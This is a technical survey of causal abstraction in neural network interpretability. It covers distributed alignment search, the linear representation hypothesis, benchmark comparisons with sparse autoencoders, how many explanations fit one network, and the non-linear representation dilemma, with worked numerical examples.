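In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues turn the theory into a principle they call "no computation without abstraction", which holds that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers had already defended a version of the idea that an implementation must mirror the causal structure of a computation, and the new principle makes precise what mirroring means.

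The principle is first presented only as a necessary condition, for two reasons. One is that some philosophers hold that a system implements an algorithm only if its internal states also represent the right things. On that view, matching causes and effects would not be enough. The principle's name plays on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation".

The essay leaves this question open but suggests that causal role may be a large part of the answer. On one account, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The two neurons for B1 in the equality network meet all three conditions. They carry information about whether the first pair is alike, and the output depends on that information. They can also be wrong, since after the swap in the table above they indicate an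 alike pair when the input has an unlike one.

The other reason is that the principle allows any translation that loses no information. For example, a second device for the equality task could have two parts, D1 and D2. D1 checks whether the first pair is alike, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No part of this device checks the second pair by itself. But if we define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal, the device translates perfectly into the algorithm with B1, B2 and C.

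This translation requires odd interventions. To set B1 to 1 while leaving B2 alone, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also give D2 a new rule that depends only on the second pair. That is closer to rebuilding the device than to changing a value in it, so it seems wrong to say that the device computed whether the second pair was alike. A later theorem shows that unrestricted translations allow far stranger matches.

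Even so, Geiger and colleagues say later in the essay that they are inclined to accept the condition as sufficient too. A translation of this kind shows exactly how to control a system in terms of the algorithm's variables, and on Woodward's view of explanation we can't ask for much more if we only want to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Geiger and colleagues want tighter limits on translations when an explanation must predict how a system will handle new inputs. A child who solves the puzzle with shapes and then sees arrows for the first time will succeed if the arrows feed into the same check for "alike". The second device has no such check for the second pair, so the translation gives us no reason to expect it to succeed.

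## Finding variables that are spread over many neurons

In the hand-built equality network, each variable of the algorithm has its own pair of neurons. In a trained network, however, a variable usually affects many neurons, and each of those neurons also responds to other things. Before researchers can swap such a variable between two runs, they have to work out which part of the activations represents it.

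### Why one neuron is rarely one variable

In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activation across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. The cognitive scientists Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart and James McClelland developed this idea in 1986. Smolensky also suggested analyzing a layer along axes other than its individual neurons, as the methods in this section do.

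One reason networks use distributed representations is that they may need to ketrack of far more concepts than a layer has neurons. A layer of d neurons has only d directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent more than d concepts if few are active at once. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, reading along its arrow gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. All three concepts can therefore be read correctly when one is active at a time, but each changes the first neuron's activation, so that neuron has no single meaning.

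Larger layers gain much more from this. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if every feature is a direction and a linear function has to read it out.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The arrows in this example illustrate the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, but the observation behind it is older. In 2013, researchers found that the vectors a language model assigned to words obeyed rough equations such as

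king − queen ≈ man − woman.

If gender corresponds to a direction in the space of word vectors, adding one fixed vector turns the vector for a male word into the vector for its female counterpart. How well such regularities hold depends heavily on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent all their features linearly, and the weak version says that they represent some of them this way. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Linear probes can recover sentiment, political leaning and the latitude of a city from the activations of language models, and adding the right vector to the activations often changes the output accordingly. When Anthropic researchers strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet,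 a 2024 model, its answers began to focus on the bridge.

The weak version is almost impossible to refute, however, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's were right 99% of the time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

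The evidence is against the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and some numbers along a spiral. In two models, a linear function could map a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive, apparently because pairs of companies and executives are rarer in the training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

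Some of these counterexamples are more damaging than others. The circle that represents the day of the week fits in a plane, though not on a line, so a method that looks for subspaces of two or more dimensions can still find it. Such a method needs each variable to have its own linear subspace of activation space.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to search for such regions, called distributed alignment search (DAS). Earlier work had tried one group of neurons after another, which is slow and can't succeed if the variables share neurons. DAS works as follows:

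1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R. This describes the same activations along new axes.
3. Replace the first k numbers of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
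5. Compare the output with the one the algorithm gives after the same swap, and use gradient descent to adjust R so that the two agree more often.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 replace the base activations h(base) with

Rᵀ [(I − P) R h(base) + P R h(source)],

where P keeps the first k numbers of a vector and sets the others to zero, I is the identity matrix, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Researchers usually repeat the search for several values of k and, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), score the result on interventions that they did not use in training.

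The DAS paper illustrates this with a network that computes "p AND q". The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and there are two hidden neurons:

- H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
- output = H1 + H2 − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

The network is right on all four inputs. The algorithm has one variable for the value of p and another for q. Suppose we assign the p variable to H1 and the q variable to H2. We take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, and copy the p variable from the source into the base. The algorithm now has two true values, so it outputs "true". But copying H1 in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

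The weights happen to be those of a 20-degree rotation (0.94 is the cosine of 20 degrees and 0.34 the sine). If we turn the axes by the same angle, the new coordinates are

- Y1 = 0.94 × H1 + 0.34 × H2, which equals p
- Y2 = −0.34 × H1 + 0.94 × H2, which equals q

Copying Y1 from the source and rotating back sets H1 to 0.60 and H2 to 1.28. The output is 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts.

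DAS has to find the angle by trial and error. The table shows the output for two swaps of the variable for p at different angles. The algorithm's answer is "true" for both swaps, so both outputs should be positive.

| Angle of the new axes | Base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Base (1, 1), source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.16 |

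The first swap pushes the angle up and the second pushes it down, and only angles in a narrow range around 20 degrees give the right answer for both. Before any rotation, 15 of the 16 possible swaps of H1 already give the right answer, which is an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 94%. But swapping a neuron that has no effect on the output would score 75%.

### Variables that no rotation can separate

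Rotations preserve right angles, so DAS can separate two variables only if they occupy perpendicular subspaces. In the second adding network from the first section, the sum of the first two numbers and the third number each have their own direction, but the two directions are not perpendicular. If we use the direction for the sum as the axis for S1 and copy its value from [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5], S1 becomes 9 as intended. But the swap also changes the third number from 5 to 1, so the network outputs 10 instead of 14. No other rotation of L1 and L3 does better on all inputs. The formal theory also allows translations that are not rotations, so a failed search with DAS doesn't show that the algorithm is absent.

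Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a trained network whose variables have no separate subspaces (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They studied recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single vector. The networks had to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols, and even the smallest got 95% of sequences exactly right.

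Csordás and colleagues used a variant of DAS to test whether each position in the sequence had its own subspace. They swapped tokens between sequences and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both kinds of subspace worked in large networks but failed in the smallest.

| Numbers in the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
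|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last row tests a different idea, which the researchers had after noticing that the small networks let in less and less of each new token. In simplified form, a small network might store the sequence "b d a" as

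h = 1 × b + 0.1 × d + 0.01 × a,

where b, d and a stand for the tokens' vectors. Each token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its size gives its position. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token that dominates the vector, b. It then receives b back as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves d as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can reach each layer only by peeling off the one before. It saves space, since a network with 64 numbers needs to tell apart only 30 directions instead of 270, one for each token in each position.

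To change the token at one position, the researchers added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for that position. This worked 87% of the time in the networks with 64 numbers, but only 21% of the time when they held the scaling fixed. It also worked in the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that their flexible scaling can imitate those subspaces. So we can't tell which code a network uses just because this type of intervention succeeds. The case for the onion code in small networks also depends on the linear methods having failed there.

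Nobody has shown that large transformers use onion codes. They suit a network that recalls items in a fixed order, but would be a poor way to store facts that a model needs at unpredictable times.

### The trained equality network

The first real test of DAS was the equality task from the previous section. Geiger and colleagues trained the network this time instead of choosing its weights. It had three hidden layers, represented each object as a random vector, and gave the right answer even for objects that were not in its training data. They tried three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm, where guessing would score about 50%.

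| Intermediate variables of the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair matches, and whether the right pair matches | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 55% | 52% |

These scores are the best from several settings with three training runs each, measured on the same interventions that DAS trained on, so they are somewhat inflated. Still, the differences between the algorithms are large. The network's first layer contains both comparisons, and the second layer has presumably started to combine them. The algorithm with only the left comparison also does well because it is a less detailed version of the one with both. Without a rotation, the best assignment of the two comparisons to groups of neurons in the first layer reached only 73%.

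A subspace that stored both objects of the left pair would also get a perfect score, because copying both objects copies the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran a second search inside the subspace for the left comparison, looking for the identity of the first object. They found nothing above chance, so in this network the subspace stores the relation without the objects.

BERT gave a different result. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100% in the ninth layer. But the second search recovered the identity of the first word from the same subspace with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace stored the two words themselves, not the relation between them. This is a good reason to check what else can be recovered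 from a subspace before naming it.

The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance. IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random layer has many more directions to choose from.

### Comparing prices in Alpaca

DAS requires a separate search for every subspace size, and a layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this obstacle with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each variable gets a stretch of the rotated axes between two movable boundaries, b1 and b2. The share of axis k that the method swaps is

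sigmoid((k − b1) / β) × sigmoid((b2 − k) / β),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At first β is large and the boundaries are blurred, so gradient descent can move them. As β shrinks towards zero, each axis ends up either inside or outside the stretch.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from 2023. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They wrote down four algorithms that would always be right and searched for the variables of each in seven of the model's 32 layers.

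| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 90% | About 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 86% | About 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The point halfway between the limits | 70% | About 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, stored together | 72% | About 60% |

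The algorithms with yes-or-no comparisons fit much better than the other two. (IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.) The variables appeared at about the tenth layer, shortly after the end of the price, and again at the last token before the answer. In successful searches, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the dimensions. The result for the second algorithm is more informative, despite its lower score, because the result for the left boundary alone doesn't show how Alpaca checks the upper limit.

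A rotation matrix for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, enough to raise the worry that the search fits quirks of its training examples. Wu and colleagues checked whether the same rotation still worked after they changed the task:

- With the limits changed from $5.49 and $8.49 to $2.51 and $5.51, IIA for the left boundary was 95%, compared with 94% for the original limits.
- With irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, IIA for both boundaries was 83%.
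- With "True" and "False" as the answers instead of "yes" and "no", it was also 83%.
- On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, it was 71%.

The last figure suggests that when Alpaca fails, it still makes the same comparisons and the error arises elsewhere. As a control, the researchers also ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights. There the search reached an IIA of up to 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the more common answer. The IIA fell to 0% in every robustness check, so the checks are better evidence than the original scores.

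These four algorithms are only a few of those that could solve the task. Wu and colleagues say that even a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, but that other structures could also be correct.

### A benchmark for the methods

By 2025 there were many methods for finding circuits and variables, and most papers tested their own method in their own way. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the same tasks and models. The tasks included the indirect-object sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models ranged from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

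One track of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to the whole network. For each size, it measures the share f of the model's performance that the circuit recovers. It then averages f over all sizes, which gives a higher score to circuits that do the task well. It also averages the distance between f and 1, which is small when the circuits behave like the full model, including its errors.

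EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients, did best overall. It often beat even exact patching, the method it approximates. On the indirect-object task, both came within 0.03 of GPT-2's behaviour on average, but on Qwen 2.5 the distance was 0.49 for exact patching and 0.02 for EAP-IG. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain the gap. Both methods also measure connections one at a time, whereas the benchmark removes many at once.

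The other track is for variables, with IIA as the score on most tasks. DAS competed here with sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for breaking activations into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy an activation vector h by way of a much longer list of features f:

- f = ReLU(A h + a)
- copy of h = B f + b

Training penalises both errors in the autoencoder's copy and the total size of the features, so only a few features are active for any one token. Researchers don't specify which concepts the features should represent. They hope each feature will have one meaning, even though the neurons have several.

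To test this, Mueller and colleagues used gradient descent to pick the best set of autoencoder features for each variable. They did the same with the raw dimensions of the activation vector and with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The scores below are averages over the layers of Llama 3.1.

| Method | Position of the right answer, colour questions | Position of the right answer, science questions | Continent of a city |
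|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Raw dimensions | 66% | 69% | 68% |
| Principal components | 53% | 72% | 62% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 58% | 55% | 64% |
| Swapping the whole vector | 46% | 47% | 53% |

DAS had an advantage because it is the only method here that uses the algorithm to guide how it builds its features. Comparing autoencoder features with raw dimensions is fairer, and the raw dimensions did better in each of these columns. This is serious evidence against using sparse autoencoders to locate a variable that researchers have already defined. It is weaker evidence about their other use, suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

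The benchmark also covers the indirect-object circuit, where the S-inhibition heads carry both the repeated name and its position. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the two signals and measured the squared error in predicting the model's preference between the names. Assigning each signal to whole heads gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08, so the two signals share heads but can be at least partly separated within them.

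*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open competition later that year produced better scores on both tracks. For circuits, averaging the rankings of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect was positive on some samples and negative on others. For variables, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama 3.1, this raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. It did not improve the result for the carry in addition, which no method had located well. Arad and colleagues are cautious about the gains because a flexible enough non-linear map may itself compute a variable that the network lacks.

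### Training a network to follow an algorithm

DAS keeps the network fixed and adjusts the translation. Earlier, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), Geiger, Wu and colleagues fixed the translation and trained the network to fit it. In their method, interchange intervention training, researchers choose in advance which neurons should correspond to each variable. They swap those neurons' values between two runs and adjust the network's weights until its output matches the algorithm's under the same swap. If the mismatch falls to zero for every pair of inputs, the network is guaranteed, for each variable taken separately, to implement the algorithm in the sense of causal abstraction.

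Their smallest example is another network for "p AND q":

- H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
- H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q
- output = H1 + H2 − 1, where a positive number means "true"

The network gives the right answer for all four inputs, so ordinary training on right and wrong answers would have no mistakes to correct. But if we copy H1 from the run on p = 1, q = 0 into the run on p = 0, q = 1, the output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, or "false", while the algorithm combines two true values and outputs "true". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so IIA is 81.25%. A single training step on one failed swap raises the larger weights slightly and the constant from −1 to about −0.95. The same swap then gives 0.13, or "true", and IIA is 100%.

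Geiger and colleagues tested interchange intervention training on three larger tasks. In one, the network sees four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the others it should report. In another, the network turns a written command into moves on a grid. The third was the language-inference task with quantifiers and negations from the previous section. They compared the method with two other ways of using the same algorithm: training the network to predict the intermediate values as extra outputs, and generating extra training examples. On all three tasks, networks trained with interchange interventions were the most accurate on unfamiliar combinations and followed the algorithm most closely.

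This method has three drawbacks. Each training example needs a run on the source input as well as one on the base. Researchers must also know a suitable algorithm before they start, which rules the method out for most of what language models do. Finally, success is evidence about the network they have trained, not about how a network would have solved the task by itself.

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, use one network as the model for another, so they do not need a known algorithm. They aim to explain in words why a finished classifier, such as one that flags offensive memes, made a decision. A language model receives the classifier's internal representation of the meme and writes an explanation, and a copy of the classifier's final layers has to reach the same decision from the language model's output. During training, they swap a random 20% of the neurons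 in both the original layers and the copy and penalise any difference in the results. A second penalty keeps the copy's weights close to the original's. In most cases, the explainer mimicked the classifier better with both penalties than when it was trained on the classifier's decisions alone. However, the swaps constrain only the numbers that pass from the language model to the copy, so a person who reads the explanation may still take away a reason that played no part in the decision.

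## Whether the matching algorithm is unique, and whether any algorithm can be matched

Wu and colleagues warned that even a perfect score for one of their price-comparison algorithms would not rule out other causal structures in Alpaca. How much this matters depends on how many other algorithms would pass the same test. If several incompatible algorithms match a network, we can't tell which one it follows, and if every algorithm matches every network, a match isn't evidence that a network implements any particular algorithm.

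### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could try candidate explanations one by one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A full explanation needs an algorithm and a place in the network for each of its variables. Researchers can look for either one first, and Méloux and colleagues tried both orders:

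- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network and kept those that gave the right answer on all the test data. In each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two formulas for XOR and tried to assign their intermediate gates to groups of neurons in every possible way. They kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, leaving out those that a broader assignment already covered.

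The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each of the two formulas.

In another of their XOR networks, the same activation of a neuron can be read in two ways. To read a neuron as a gate, we choose a cutoff and count activations above it as "true".

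| Input | Activation | True with a cutoff of −0.003? | True with a cutoff of 0.321? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Above 0.321 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | In between | Yes | No |
| 1, 1 | Below −0.003 | No | No |

The neuron computes "not both" with the lower cutoff and "neither" with the higher one. Either reading can be extended to a complete formula for XOR, and the circuit containing the neuron has 24 readings.

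Some of the variety is only notation. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on this network, and four had perfect assignments. One is "at least one, and not both". Another, "not (both or neither)", is the same explanation in different words, because it uses the same neurons and replaces each variable with its opposite. The other two add a superfluous second check that at least one input is true. So these aren't four really different algorithms. The uncertainty about location is harder to dismiss, because each formula fits two or four different sets of neurons.

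### More neurons and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on single logic gates and varied the number of neurons in the two hidden layers. The table gives the median number of explanations, leaving out networks for which they found none.

| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

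Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first counts are too low, because the researchers had time to test only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates learned at once rose to four, and showed no clear trend after that. The researchers had expected a fall because a network trained on more tasks should have less unused capacity. We can't extrapolate from these toy networks to language models, because language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks.

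A somewhat larger network distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The researchers could search only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Alternative circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a language model has several faithful circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same output vector. If the model scores its answer well above the alternatives, the small difference between their outputs doesn't change the answer.

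*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the statistics of the input while keeping the task fixed, in Pythia models (a family of open language models) with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found different circuits for different inputs, but the circuits were interchangeable, so it matters little which one a researcher reports. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. A company that had to file a circuit with a regulator as an explanation of its model would then have a serious problem, because another defensible analysis could support a different explanation.

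*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The number of alternative explanations therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Stricter tests and looser standards

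Some of the ambiguity comes from weak tests. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a system copies its input X into two components, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Either component is enough to produce the right output. A circuit that contains only A, with B fixed at 0, is therefore perfectly faithful, and so is one that contains only B. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between them. Setting one component at a time breaks the tie:

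| Experiment | Full system | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the full system in every row. But interventions don't always leave only one match. The algorithm-first search on the XOR network used them and still found 159 assignments.

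Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. The pragmatic one is to give up on uniqueness and accept any explanation that lets us predict or control the network well enough for our purpose. Physicists, after all, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and predict the same results.

The strict response is to add requirements until only one explanation meets them. Preferring simpler explanations didn't achieve this in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a different one. They suggest using more of the theory of causal abstraction, by accounting for all the network's states and giving a causal reason for every component left out. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one score.

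The pragmatic response is reasonable as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything we intend to do. The comparison with physics makes this response look stronger than it is, because the two formulations of mechanics are equivalent for every experiment. Two explanations of a network may match on every intervention tried so far but differ on the next, as the two vault formulas do when a component fails.

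### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers have long worried that the idea of implementing a computation is empty. Under an early proposal, a physical system runs a program if we can map the system's states to the program's states so that the steps correspond. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that such a mapping is far too easy to find.

Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, B, A, and a rock warming in the sun goes through four slightly different temperatures. If we call the first and last temperatures "A" and the two in the middle "B", the rock has run the program. The same method works for any program and any object that changes enough.

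David Chalmers replied to this objection by requiring an implementation to mirror the causal structure of the computation. On his account, each part of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those physical parts must also follow the program's rules from other starting states. The labels on the rock's temperatures fail this test because they cover only the one sequence that occurred.

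Geiger and colleagues acknowledge in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that causal abstraction is open to the objection, despite having similar requirements. They describe a theorem from 2025 as an even stronger triviality argument, because it applies to an account that already includes causes and interventions.

### Any algorithm for any network

The theorem comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). It concerns alignment maps, which describe a layer's activations h in new coordinates φ(h). In distributed alignment search (DAS), φ is a rotation, and the method swaps values in the rotated coordinates and then translates back. The theorem allows φ to be any one-to-one function at each layer, however complicated.

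It has five assumptions:

1. **Countable inputs.** We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly have this property, if we ignore rounding.
3. **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, for each possible output, some activations make the network prefer that output to all others.
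4. **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. **Right answers.** The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network. The match holds for all interventions that use values from runs on real inputs, including runs that already include interventions.

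The adding network with the neat weights illustrates the proof. L3 is the sum of the first two numbers, L1 is the third number, and the output is L1 + L3. Let L2 be the sum of the last two numbers, so that the three activations together identify the input. Each input gets a serial number made of its digits, and φ replaces every coordinate with this number. The activations for [1, 3, 5] become (135, 135, 135), and those for [4, 5, 6] become (456, 456, 456).

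We assign S1, the sum of the first two numbers, to the first coordinate. Copying S1 from [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] gives (456, 135, 135). No input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. The algorithm's answer is 14, so we choose activations that make the network output 14, such as L3 = 13.5 and L1 = 0.5.

We can do the same for an algorithm that adds the last two numbers first. Copying its variable from [4, 5, 6] should give 1 + 11 = 12, so we define a different φ that translates the mixture into L3 = 11.5 and L1 = 0.5. This algorithm now matches the network too, although the network never uses the sum of the last two numbers.

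The general proof follows the same plan, layer by layer. Each coordinate identifies the whole state, so we can read any variable from any coordinate. There are only countably many mixtures, but uncountably many activation vectors lead to each output, so every mixture can have its own vector, which keeps φ one-to-one. In effect, φ contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only passes them on.

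### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The proof shows only that such maps exist. To test whether researchers would find them in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiment on the equality task, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. They compared unrotated neurons, linear maps like those of DAS, and non-linear maps built from an invertible neural network.

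Linear maps gave results similar to the original ones. IIA was high in the early layers and much lower in the third, for both the algorithm that compares the two pairs and the one that compares only the left pair. With non-linear maps, both algorithms matched almost perfectly in every layer. The conclusion that the comparisons are in the first layer therefore depends on the choice of map.

The most powerful maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights. These networks can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, but a trained map can supply the right answer during an intervention.

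None of the three kinds of map matched one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million inputs through the network. No two produced the same activations, so the activations probably still contained the information about the first object. A map trained on 1,000 examples reached an IIA above 99% on those examples, while one trained on 1.28 million stayed below 55% even on its own training data.

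The map was probably too small to store so large a table. The trained network also makes the map harder to learn by pushing inputs together when their pairs compare in the same way. In the third layer, the closest inputs whose pairs compared in the same way were about 45 times closer than the closest inputs whose pairs compared differently. The low score is therefore evidence that this map is hard to learn, but it doesn't show that no such map exists.

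Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. Of the four Pythia models they tested, only the two largest (160 and 410 million parameters) learned the task. But non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained versions of all four.

When the training and test sentences had different names, Sutter and colleagues could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still worked perfectly and a linear one fairly well. Testing on new names can therefore expose a map that has mostly memorised its examples. But the experiment used only one algorithm, so we don't know whether testing on new names would also distinguish a right algorithm from a wrong one in a trained model.

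In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues addressed that problem by using networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does. One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes "left and middle" and "middle and right" separately and then checks whether either is true. The other, And-Or, computes "left or right" and combines the result with the middle pair. They used interchange intervention training to produce two networks, one following each algorithm, and then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives approximate scores at the layer they had trained.

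| Network trained to follow | Type of map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| And-Or | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| Either | Non-linear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear maps did not distinguish between the two. This is stronger evidence than the results on untrained networks, because here we know which algorithm is correct. But it doesn't show that linear maps would do as well on an ordinary network, because the training had placed the variables in separate groups of neurons, which makes them easy to find with a linear map.

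### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers who allow only simple maps may miss variables that a network uses, such as the onion codes in small recurrent networks. If they allow powerful maps, they may find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how powerful a map should be.

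Research on probes went through the same debate, because a large probe can learn the task by itself. Besides Hewitt and Liang's control task, researchers proposed weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody settled the debate. Causal abstraction was supposed to improve on probing by testing what a network uses. It does test this for a given map, but a complex enough map can also learn the task by itself.

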